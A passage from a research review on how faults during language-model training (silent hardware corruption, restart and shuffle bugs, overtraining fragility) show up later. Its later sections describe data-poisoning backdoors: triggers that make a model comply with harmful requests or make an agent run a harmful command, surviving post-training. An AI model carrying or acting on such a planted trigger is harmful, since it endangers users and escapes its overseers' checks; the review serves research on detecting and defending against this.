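Altenbernd's strongest faults measurably raised the ordinary loss. They affected the backward pass, occurred about once every 100 steps, and lasted one to five steps each. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50 for a 60-million-weight model and 3.34 instead of 3.26 for a 1.3-billion-weight model. The faults set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. As a stress test, Altenbernd injected far more faults than occur in real runs.

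Altenbernd found that forward-pass faults rarely affected the final loss, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found them among the most harmful. Altenbernd trained on a single chip with temporary faults, so the two sets of experiments differed in both fault patterns and averaging across chips.

### Why attention can hide a fault

*TrainSDC* (August 2026) compares faults in different parts of the network under the same conditions. The researchers trained two language models, with 135 million and 124 million weights. In about 1% of training steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in the output of a chosen computation in one layer of each model.

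Many faults raised the loss sharply above that of a clean run, but the increase then faded. Faults in the query and key computations barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest increases by the end. The pattern held when the researchers injected faults into another layer, used a tenth as many faulty steps, or corrupted a fixed 1% of the numbers.

Queries and keys are parts of a network's attention mechanism. For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current word's query with the keys of the words it may draw on and gives each of these a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

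share of word j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score) over all the words.

The output is the average of the words' values, weighted by these shares. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3.

| Case | Shares | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Third score becomes 1,000 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Third value becomes 3,000 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 271 |

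A fault in a query or key can corrupt an attention score, but the attention weights still lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The output therefore stays within the range of the correct values, although the network attends to the wrong word. A corrupted value, by contrast, keeps its abnormal size and disturbs everything after it. An engineer can notice this disturbance, and later layers and clean training steps gradually remove it.

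This explains why query and key faults are hard to see, but it explains less well why their effects last. The researchers suggest that the altered attention continues to influence later updates, but they did not trace how. Altenbernd's results show that the faults are visible before softmax, where faults in one computation raised the largest attention scores to between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20, while scores in a healthy run changed smoothly.

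### How large the hidden harm is

The rises in final loss in this comparison are small enough that variation between runs matters. Repeating a run without injected faults changed the final loss by up to 0.000456 in one model and 0.000389 in the other. The researchers report each rise as a multiple of these figures, so a rise can clearly exceed the variation between runs and still have little practical effect.

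Later experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers trained Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random weights and corrupted ten numbers at almost every step between 1,222 and 2,035, in both the forward and backward passes and in many parts of the network. They then repeated the runs while protecting either the queries and keys or the backward pass.

| Protection | Llama: final rise in loss | Qwen: final rise in loss |
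|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Queries and keys only | 0.0169 | 0.0215 |
| Backward pass only | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

Protecting the queries and keys reduced the final rise by only 0.0003 in Llama and 0.0015 in Qwen. Almost all the lasting harm in these runs came from the backward pass. Query and key faults did very little damage at this intensity, though they may be the hardest to detect. The unprotected runs broke down completely when 100,000 numbers were corrupted each time.

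Llama's loss rose by 0.0172 in total, which corresponds to an increase of about 1.7% in perplexity. Its perplexity on new text rose by 4.04, which implies a starting perplexity of roughly 230, so the model was still at a very early stage of training. The damaged model's top prediction for the next token matched the clean model's in 94.2% of cases.

It is also uncertain how long the damage would last. The researchers kept injecting faults during the last stretch before the final measurement, so the models had no long period without faults in which to recover. A loss that barely moves at first and is higher at the end fits a delayed defect, but the reported figures do not show when the gap appeared, and a few hundred steps is a short time in pretraining.

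### Whether the timing of a fault matters

The runs in *TrainSDC* all had faults injected in the same stretch of training, so they cannot show whether an earlier fault does more harm. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, came closer to testing this, using 12 machines with real faults. They trained one set of models on these machines from the start, and another set on a healthy machine for 2,000 steps before moving to the faulty ones. The learning rate rose during the first 1,750 steps, and the other settings were the same in both sets.

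| First step on the faulty machine | Steps on the faulty machine | Worst final result | Machines with a loss over 0.5% above the healthy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | Training failed on one machine | 5 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | Loss 0.05% higher | 0 |

Pei and colleagues concluded that silent corruption does more harm while the learning rate is still rising. The difference is large, and 1,000 extra steps on a faulty machine seem unlikely to explain all of it. However, they chose a later stretch in which training on a healthy machine was stable. Late corruption can also do harm. With another learning rate and a longer Adam memory, models that moved to the faulty machines at step 3,000 did worse on five of them, by up to 1.21%.

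In their experiments with training from the start, raising β from 0.95 to 0.999 increased the worst rise in the loss from 0.17% to 3.08%. The worked example predicts an increase, but the longer memory also made training less stable on the healthy machine. Either the effect in the example or this instability could have made the faults more harmful.

Tyagi and colleagues also varied when the defects began. Defects that began at step 2,571 led to a wider spread of final perplexities than those that began at step 5,142 or 7,713. But the defects were permanent, so an earlier start also meant a longer exposure. Altenbernd showed that the length of exposure matters even when the starting step is the same. A fault that began at step 500 and lasted one step left the final loss at its normal 4.30, while one that lasted nine steps raised it to 4.35.

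Late faults can look worse than early ones because the network has less time left to recover, as with late lesions in Marchman's networks. In He's experiments, most of the slight losses of accuracy came from faults late in training, and a little extra training largely removed those losses.

These hardware experiments support the claim that faults can do hidden harm, and they suggest that training is more fragile near the start. They do not test whether there is a critical period, because in the experiments that compared different starting points, the early damage never stopped. None of them gave every run the same short fault and the same amount of clean training afterwards, as Thomas and Johnson did with lesions.

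### Catching faults during training

Engineers usually respond to a bad machine by removing it and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. This works only if they notice the fault soon enough, since every later checkpoint may contain corrupted weights or optimiser state. Most proposed checks are therefore designed to detect a fault within a step or two and then repeat the suspect computation.

In the *TrainSDC* runs with ten corrupted numbers, an alarm for spikes in the loss did not help Llama. The model's final rise was 0.0172, the same as with no protection. Many programs skip any step that produces an infinite or invalid number, but training on one of Pei's faulty machines still failed with this safeguard because the gradients had already begun to explode. Checksums can verify a matrix multiplication with little extra computation, but they did not reliably detect the errors of the 15 faulty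 machines in the February 2025 experiments.

He's method checks whether the optimiser's gradient history or the running averages in the normalisation layers exceed an upper limit for healthy training. If they do, the program repeats the last two steps. For the translation model, the limit on gradient history was 28.2, while the faults that caused a slow loss of accuracy produced values of at least 270 million. Altenbernd objects that gradients in language models can reach extreme values without a fault, so such a limit is hard to justify.

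Altenbernd's check detects sudden jumps in the size of Adam's updates and is more sensitive when the gradient norm also jumps. When it detects one, it recomputes the step. In the 10,000-step experiments, this brought the loss of all three model sizes back to that of the clean runs, though the injected faults never recurred during recomputation.

Because query and key faults leave little trace, *TrainSDC* computes all queries and keys twice and compares the results. A second check compares signal strength across chips. For the backward pass, the program multiplies the loss by 2^15, which scales every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 2^15 before updating the weights.

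The multiplication protects small gradients because of how computers store the exponent. In the BF16 format, a gradient of 2^−20 has an exponent field of 01101011. If the fourth bit flips from 0 to 1, the gradient is multiplied by 65,536. After multiplication by 2^15, the field is 01111010, and flipping the same bit divides the gradient by 65,536. The network then loses one gradient for one step, which does far less harm than applying a hugely inflated one.

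With all three protections, the final rise in loss was practically zero when each fault corrupted ten numbers. The forward-pass checks flagged only 43% of forward-pass faults in Llama and 41% in Qwen, so most of the faults they missed must have been almost harmless.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, describes a system that ByteDance has used on real training runs. A lightweight first stage looks for signs of corruption, and a second stage verifies them. The table compares the extra training time each method needs when it finds no fault.

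| Method | Main check | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| He | Limits on running averages | 0.003–0.025% |
| Lei and colleagues | Cheap sensing, then verification | 0.86% |
| Altenbernd | Jumps in the size of updates | About 1% |
| *TrainSDC* | Repeated attention computations, signal strength and gradient scaling | 1.65% (Llama), 6.76% (Qwen) |

The system that Lei and colleagues describe identified 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty chips in 35 million GPU-hours. The true number of incidents may be higher, since the system's second stage can confirm only incidents that the first stage has detected.

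## Interruptions and bugs in real training runs

Besides faulty chips, machine crashes, cable failures and programming mistakes also disturb long training runs, so a large run stops and restarts many times. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, studied a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. They counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day for the whole job if each server had eight GPUs, the usual number. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and GPU memory was the most common cause.

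New types of chip fail more often. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) reports that a cluster of just over 1,600 chips averaged 5.52 disruptions a day early on, roughly ten times Meta's rate for the same number of chips.

Silent data corruption accounts for few of the known interruptions. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google, which estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Google's rate would make four to eight events in 54 days. In the later Meta job, 37 of 678 interruptions came from silent corruption or invalid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, sometimes after several days of work. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

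These figures include only the corruption that someone noticed. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 machines at ByteDance that silently corrupted data during training although they had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

### Restoring a run

An interruption costs time, but it need not change the model. Each training step is a calculation of the form

next state = F(current state, batch of data, random numbers),

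where the state consists of the weights and the optimiser state. Suppose that a program saves a checkpoint at step 1,000 and crashes at step 1,300. If it restores the saved state and then gets the same batches and random numbers as before, it repeats the 300 lost steps and ends up exactly where it was. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, set this as their standard for recovery: after every step, the weights and the loss must match those of a run that never failed. The standard assumes that the chips always produce the same result from the same input. In practice they may add numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits, so a restored run can drift away from the original much as two clean runs drift apart.

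Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its training runs in detail, began training a model with 32 billion weights on machines that the provider could take back at any time. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the run recovered from these interruptions almost automatically, and its serious problems had other causes.

Damage can occur when a program restores only part of what it needs. If the latest weights are lost, the program can go back to an older checkpoint, which takes more time but does no harm. A mixture of old and new weights is more dangerous. It can arise if a machine fails midway through an optimiser update and the program tries to continue from what is left in memory. Kim and colleagues avoid this by recording which blocks of weights the optimiser has finished updating, so it can complete the update after a failure.

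Losing the optimiser state has less obvious effects. Besides its running averages m and v, the full version of Adam keeps a step count, which it uses to correct the averages for starting at zero. The table gives the size of the first update after a faulty restart, for a weight whose gradient is always 1. A normal update has size 1.

| What the restart loses | First update, β = 0.95 | First update, β = 0.999 |
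|---|---|---|
| The averages m and v | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| The step count, which returns to 1 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0.999, losing only the averages is the worst of these errors. The updates grow to 6.6 times their normal size after 12 steps and stay more than 10% too large for about 1,750 steps. Clipping the gradients does not help, because the gradients are normal. Losing both the averages and the count looks harmless here only because the gradient never changes. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, they largely cancel out in m, which normally keeps the updates small, so the first update without that history is about four times the usual size.

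One of the ByteDance runs that Zhou and colleagues studied diverged after a restart because the program had overwritten the optimiser's step count. Engineers took three days to find the cause.

The program must also restore its position in the data. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) explains that the same seed (the number from which a program generates its random numbers), data files and mixing proportions produce the same batches in every run. A program that loses its place will therefore start again from the first batch. If this happens 40% of the way through a run of fixed length, the model sees the first 40% of its text twice and never sees the last 40%, which is a form of deprivation rather than a lesion. The run does not crash, and the training loss may look slightly better than it should because the model has already seen the repeated text.

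Losing the random numbers is usually the mildest of these errors, because a new sequence is as good as the old one.

At very large scales, exact recovery may take too long. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, so the GPUs would be training only 44% of the time. Their system restarts only the group of machines with the failure while the others continue, so recovery is not exact and some steps use less data than others. In tests on 256 GPUs, this made training somewhat less even but did not significantly affect the quality of the final model.

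### Two chips with the same random numbers

The company Hugging Face lost about a trillion tokens of training to a bug in a model's starting weights. Its engineers describe in *The Smol Training Playbook* how they trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. The model did not fit on one GPU, so the program split its large blocks of weights between two, a method called tensor parallelism. Each GPU generated random starting weights for its own share, but both used the same seed by mistake, so the two shares were not independent.

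Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same output and receive identical gradients, so training does little to make them different. A network with many such pairs has fewer useful units than its size suggests, rather like a network that lost some units before training. Hugging Face says only that the starting weights were correlated, but such duplication could explain what its engineers saw next.

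For the first two days, SmolLM3's loss fell smoothly and its benchmark scores rose. At around one trillion tokens, the engineers compared its scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same point in training. SmolLM3 scored lower, although it was larger and had better data.

The engineers had already tested almost every other difference between the two models, so they suspected tensor parallelism. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without, keeping everything else the same. The first version had a consistently higher loss and lower scores. Giving each GPU its own seed removed the difference. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, then restarted SmolLM3 from scratch. Continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

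In the controlled comparison, the damaged model's loss was higher throughout, so the defect's effect was not delayed. The original loss curve had looked healthy because the engineers had no clean run to compare it with. Their earlier trials of the 3-billion-weight model also used tensor parallelism and so had the same bug, which meant they did not provide a clean comparison either.

Microsoft's engineers lost more time to a similar fault. *SIGMA* reports that badly chosen starting weights in one type of layer wasted 15 days of training, and that finding the cause took 14 days. It also describes an instability that went unnoticed for 25,000 steps before the loss suddenly jumped. The instability came from the model's design and training settings and did not occur in smaller models, so a trial run on a smaller model would not have revealed it.

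### A problem that fine-tuning brought to light

Marin finished the first full round of pretraining its model with 8 billion weights after 4.78 trillion tokens. It reports that the model then scored 65.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 63.9% for the similar OLMo 2 7B. But Marin's model performed poorly after fine-tuning.

The team suspected the learning rate was still too high when this round ended, so they lowered it by another factor of ten over about 100 billion more tokens. The model did better after fine-tuning, but its training loss slowly began to rise. Neither resetting the optimiser state nor removing weight decay stopped this. When the engineers tracked the size of the weights in each part of the network, they found that those in the output layer were growing out of control.

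The team initially left out z-loss, a small penalty that discourages extreme scores in the output layer, because training was stable without it. When the loss later rose, adding the penalty stopped the rise. The team did not restart the run, but used the penalty in the last stage of pretraining, which ended at about 12.7 trillion tokens.

Of the cases in these records, this one is the closest to harm that stays hidden until post-training. Good benchmark scores did not predict how well the model would fine-tune. But the missing penalty was probably not the main reason the model fine-tuned poorly, since fine-tuning improved when the learning rate fell, even as the loss rose. The penalty mattered only at learning rates far below those of the main run, so no ordinary measurement taken earlier would have shown that the model needed it.

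The same model had also started training with the wrong settings for the calculation that represents word order. The team discovered this at about 2.7 trillion tokens and changed the settings without restarting. The loss spiked briefly, then training continued normally. The finished model averaged 66.6% on a set of standard tests, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose design it had copied. The early mistake did not ruin the model, but no one knows whether it left a smaller weakness, because nobody trained the same model with the right settings from the start.

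### Loss spikes and a poor shuffle

For the model with 32 billion weights, the team left out a step that normalises the queries and keys in attention, because their 8-billion-weight model and a trial run with 70 billion weights had been stable without it. The loss spiked more often than in those runs. Marin explains that the team thought the spikes were acceptable because the loss recovered quickly each time and the model was far ahead of Marin's other models for the same amount of computing.

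Marin describes several attempts to save a run that was still spiking at step 80,000. Limiting the size of gradients and updates made the spikes milder but did not prevent them. Rebuilding the optimiser state calmed the gradients for only a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimiser also failed. The team then added the missing normalisation to the network, kept the other weights from step 80,000 and raised the learning rate gradually from a low value. The loss jumped but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or about 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared. The warning signs had been visible for a long time, but the team had misjudged them.

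Another fault in the same run had almost no visible effect until the end. Near step 190,000 of a planned 192,000, the training loss suddenly shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out text did not change. Damage to the model should have changed both, so the engineers concluded that the training data had changed, even though they had not altered the mixture.

The cause was the method of shuffling. To choose the order of N pieces of text, the program sent piece number x to position

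p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. This places every piece exactly once as long as a and N have no common factor. But it can be a very poor shuffle. With a = 1, for example, it only changes the starting point and leaves neighbouring pieces together. A batch can then contain many similar texts, and a long stretch of training can differ from the rest.

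Hugging Face had caught a related problem before the main run of SmolLM3. Its program read long documents from beginning to end, so one poor code file could fill a whole batch. This made the loss noisier, and the team found the cause after an engineer remembered an older shuffling bug.

Marin's engineers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last 32,000 steps with a better shuffle. The average score on standard tests rose from 63.0% to 65.2%, and the score on a programming test from 29.3% to 42.7%. But they also replaced the mathematical texts and added more code, so the improvement does not measure the harm from the old shuffle. The repeat also kept the first 160,000 steps, which used the old shuffle, so it could not reveal any lasting harm from that stage.

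The team changed the mathematical texts because an old copy of the data had also been left, by mistake, with questions and answers from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. When the questions came in the usual format, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model, although leaked answers normally raise a score. It did much better when the questions came in the format of the leaked copy. This fault entered late in pretraining, and it shows that the apparent size of a defect can depend heavily on the format of the test.

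### What the records leave out

These accounts show that developers sometimes discover faults hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens into training. They cannot show how often this happens, because undetected faults go unreported and most developers, unlike Hugging Face and Marin, publish little about their mistakes or the runs they abandon.

Some larger companies have disclosed errors in post-training. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models during reinforcement learning. It found no clear harm but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which affected about 8% of training episodes for one model and had also occurred, unnoticed, in two earlier models.

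The accounts are also weak evidence that damage early in training is especially harmful. Only the bad starting weights were a purely early fault, complete before the first step. The missing penalty, the missing normalisation and the poor shuffle all continued until someone corrected them. Their effects may have appeared late because the faults had lasted a long time, or because the later stages of training were more sensitive to them.

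A matched clean run would help to separate these possibilities, but few developers can afford to train a large model twice. Zhou and colleagues had a clean reference for one faulty run at ByteDance, which shows unusually clearly when the trouble began. The two runs had identical losses up to step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. A bug in widely used software had corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and the error then spread to the other GPUs. Engineers had spent five days looking for the cause without success before they could compare the runs operation by operation.

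Even repeating a run can give false reassurance. In another case at ByteDance, a fault appeared in a job on 1,024 machines. When engineers repeated the job on 512 of them to save money, the fault did not recur, because the faulty machine was in the other half.

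## Pretraining damage measured before and after post-training

A language model that looks sound after pretraining but worse after post-training would be the closest match to a child whose early brain damage causes a deficit that appears only as the child grows. To look for such a model, researchers need to test models with different pretraining before and after the same post-training. Springer and colleagues made this comparison with published checkpoints.

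### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B and of two models with 7 billion weights, using the learning rate that gave each checkpoint its best result on the fine-tuning task. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations from Anthropic, longer pretraining also left OLMo-1B worse at following instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge it fell to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

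The decline began after about 2.5 trillion tokens and depended on the task. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining still improved its performance on images but lowered some of its text-only scores.

The 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 2,500 tokens per weight when its decline began. If this ratio determines the onset, the larger model would reach the same point at around 17.5 trillion tokens, so it may still decline in much longer runs.

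In the small models that the researchers trained from scratch, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate did not always prevent the harm. They fine-tuned a model with 30 million weights on six tasks after different amounts of pretraining. Very long pretraining made the model worse at predicting general web text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself on two.

### How extra training can make a model fragile

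Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features of its data before weak ones. As a stand-in for post-training, they add random noise to its weights. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb. The net effect on the loss after noise is

change in loss = c × s − s²,

where c grows with the amount of noise and the size of the network. A feature is therefore worth learning only if s is greater than c. Suppose that c is 0.8 and that the data have four features, with strengths of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The table leaves out a constant that the noise adds in every row.

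| Features learned | Loss before noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.84 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.96 |

The loss before noise falls with each row of the table, but the loss after noise is lowest when the network has learned only two features. With more noise, the loss after noise starts rising sooner. In the small language models, larger fine-tuning steps likewise made performance start to decline after less pretraining.

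Fine-tuning is not random noise, since it moves the weights in particular directions. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that covers both cases:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature in that direction.

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, and it limits the learning rate in deep linear networks. Two models can have the same pretraining loss but different curvature, in which case the same fine-tuning harms one more than the other.

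### Too much text or too small a learning rate

In the main reply to the overtraining result, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) reproduced the growing loss of old abilities but attributed it to OLMo-1B's falling learning rate rather than to the amount of text alone. If the learning rate falls to a tenth, the limit on sharpness rises tenfold, so the model can end up more fragile.

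Most schedules lower the learning rate gradually, so the two explanations are hard to separate. SmolLM3 is more useful because its developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights of successive checkpoints and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant. When the rate fell, both sharpness and the damage from fine-tuning rose sharply. They call this evidence correlational.

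The amount of text probably matters too. Watts and colleagues trained each small model on its own complete learning-rate schedule, and with the usual optimiser, the models trained on more text were still more fragile. This does not quite rule out the learning rate as the explanation, because a longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates.

Engineers can reduce the fragility late in pretraining, whatever its exact cause. Watts and colleagues used an optimiser that, at each step, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This steers training away from regions where the loss curves sharply. For a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code then raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss. They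 also took an OLMo model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of its training. Fine-tuning on mathematics then did 31% less harm to its earlier abilities.

A constant learning rate has a similar effect. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay* never lowers the rate. The table gives its scores in points above or below those of the best schedule with a falling rate.

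| Model in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The reversal is therefore not confined to the smallest models. But the tests before and after fine-tuning were different, so some of the reversal could reflect what each set of tests measures rather than a change in the models.

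*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again finds that OLMo-1B gets worse with longer pretraining when fine-tuning begins abruptly. The decline was smaller when the researchers moved gradually from the pretraining text to the instructions, or kept some pretraining text in the mix.

These results don't mean that developers should stop pretraining early. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares models trained on the amount of text the Chinchilla formula recommends, about 20 tokens per weight, with "overtrained" models, which are trained on more. The best of the overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning on three sets of questions, though the case for overtraining was somewhat weaker than before fine-tuning. A model can count as overtrained in this paper with far less text than the 2,500 tokens per weight at which OLMo-1B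 declined.

Overtraining shows convincingly that a model with a better pretraining score than another can perform worse after fine-tuning. But it is a poor model of early injury, because the fragility builds up towards the end of pretraining and changing the last few per cent of the run can reduce it.

### Corrupted data at the start or the end

Corrupted text is a more natural counterpart to injury. Much of the research on it concerns backdoors, behaviours planted through training data that appear only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Because the researchers choose what to plant and when, they can check whether it remains after further training.

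Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied where the corrupted examples fell within fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 that normally refuses harmful requests and measured how often it complied when the trigger was present. Corrupted examples spread evenly through fine-tuning had the strongest effect. A block of at least 100 at the end worked about as well, but a block at the beginning was mostly ineffective. Clean examples that came afterwards weakened the behaviour, and after 100,000 of them it had almost disappeared, however many corrupted examples the model had seen.

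One result seems to contradict this. Twenty corrupted examples were enough to plant the behaviour at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not at the end. Souly and colleagues infer that clean fine-tuning weakens a behaviour the model has already learned and also makes it harder to learn afterwards. In support of this, fewer corrupted examples were needed at the end when less clean training had come before them. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the second effect.

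Both results can hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clean training after an early block removes 70% of whatever the model has learned.

| Corrupted examples | Learned from an early block | Left after clean training | Learned from a late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 27% | 5% |
| 100 | 100% | 30% | 95% |

With 20 examples, the early block has the larger final effect because the model learns almost nothing from the late one. With 100, the model learns the behaviour from both blocks, and the late one has the larger effect because no clean training follows it. Longer clean training would shrink the values in the third column towards zero, as it did in the experiment.

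The model was more impressionable at the start, as the 20 examples show, but what it learned then usually faded, and with larger amounts of corrupted data the late block did more harm. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, even a late block had little effect, because the model was making only tiny updates by the time it arrived. The damage therefore depends on how much the model learns, how large its updates are and how much clean training follows. The model's age alone does not predict the damage, so these results do not fit a simple critical period.

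*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which more pretraining reduces the harm from wrong labels in fine-tuning. This result concerns how easily a model picks up errors, while the overtraining results, which might suggest the opposite, concern how easily it loses what it knew.

### The same corruption at different points in pretraining

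In pretraining, Souly and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment, which gives the same damage at different ages. They took checkpoints of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, from about 25%, 50% and 99% of the way through its training. They trained each on the same amount of corrupted text at the same learning rate. The text planted a harmless behaviour, switching from English to German when a trigger appeared. All three checkpoints learned it equally fast. With the original learning rates, which were higher at the earlier checkpoints, the result was similar but noisier.

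This is evidence against a window in which a model is especially easy to corrupt. It doesn't show whether early corruption lasts longer, because that would require following all three models through the same amount of clean training. The researchers followed the latest one, and its planted behaviour faded slowly over the remaining steps.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, measured forgetting over a much longer stretch of training. They ran ten experiments at once while pretraining a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. In one, they inserted single batches of ordinary text at different points. Training on a batch improved the model's predictions of it, most of all about 25 steps later, but the advantage then faded until the model did no better than one never trained on the batch. They suspect that Adam's running average of past gradients causes the short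 delay. In another experiment, they added noise to some of the training text as a hidden mark, and marks from late in the run were easier to detect in the finished model. Both results suggest that recent data have more influence than early data.

Repetition can outweigh forgetting. When the pretraining data included test questions with their answers 4 times, the model's score on them rose by about one percentage point, and with 144 repetitions it rose by 19 points. The planted behaviours in the same run also lasted until the end of pretraining, but their examples were spread over the whole run, so some came shortly before the test.

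Bordt and Pawelczyk tested these behaviours without any post-training, so their results do not show that the behaviours would survive it. They cite earlier experiments by Yiming Zhang and others, in which planted behaviours often survived post-training. Souly and colleagues write that in those experiments, a model that produced gibberish when given the trigger still did so after fine-tuning and preference training, while behaviours meant to defeat its refusals mostly disappeared.

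### Corruption that survives post-training

The most complete experiment so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them corrupted, and then used only clean data to post-train the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a harmful command when a trigger was present. The researchers counted a success if the model did this in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request.

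The table gives the success rates for the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, with two kinds of trigger.

| Stage just completed | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Preference training and reinforcement learning removed almost nothing. Success rates rose steeply with model size. After the last stage, trigger A succeeded in 13.1% of cases in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller ones had more text per weight, which may also have contributed to the difference.

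Counting one success in 32 attempts makes the rates look higher than they would for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^32.

If all requests were equally susceptible, a p of only about 8% would produce a rate of 92.7%, and a p of about 0.35% would produce 10.5%. But an agent that works all day handles many requests, so even a small p could be dangerous.

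Without a trigger, the corrupted models almost never ran the command, and models with clean pretraining never did. Corruption did not affect general ability, so benchmarks without triggers could not have revealed the difference between corrupted and clean models. After pretraining, the largest corrupted models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the corrupted models began 67.2% of their commands correctly, and the clean model began 64.6% correctly.

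Other planted behaviours did not persist after further training. Souly and colleagues trained their corrupted Pythia models to answer in English even when the question was in German, and the planted switch to German almost vanished. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a behaviour planted during fine-tuning that had succeeded more than 90% of the time.

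The kind of later training may explain part of the contrast. The Pythia models were trained to do the opposite of the planted behaviour, whereas the agents learned general skills through training that did not target it. The behaviours were also planted at different stages of training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies which found that what a model learned in pretraining is hard to remove in post-training, while the reverse is easier. But the experiments also differ in model size, amount of corrupted data and the behaviour planted, so they cannot isolate any one cause.

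Survival through post-training isn't evidence that early corruption is worse, either, because the corrupted text in the agent experiment was placed at random throughout pretraining, and much of it came near the end. A proper test would put the same amount of corrupted text only in the first tenth of pretraining for one model and only in the last tenth for another, then give both the same post-training. Models forget single batches, which suggests that the early corruption would have less effect, but rare triggers may not fade as quickly as ordinary text.

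### When to introduce safety data

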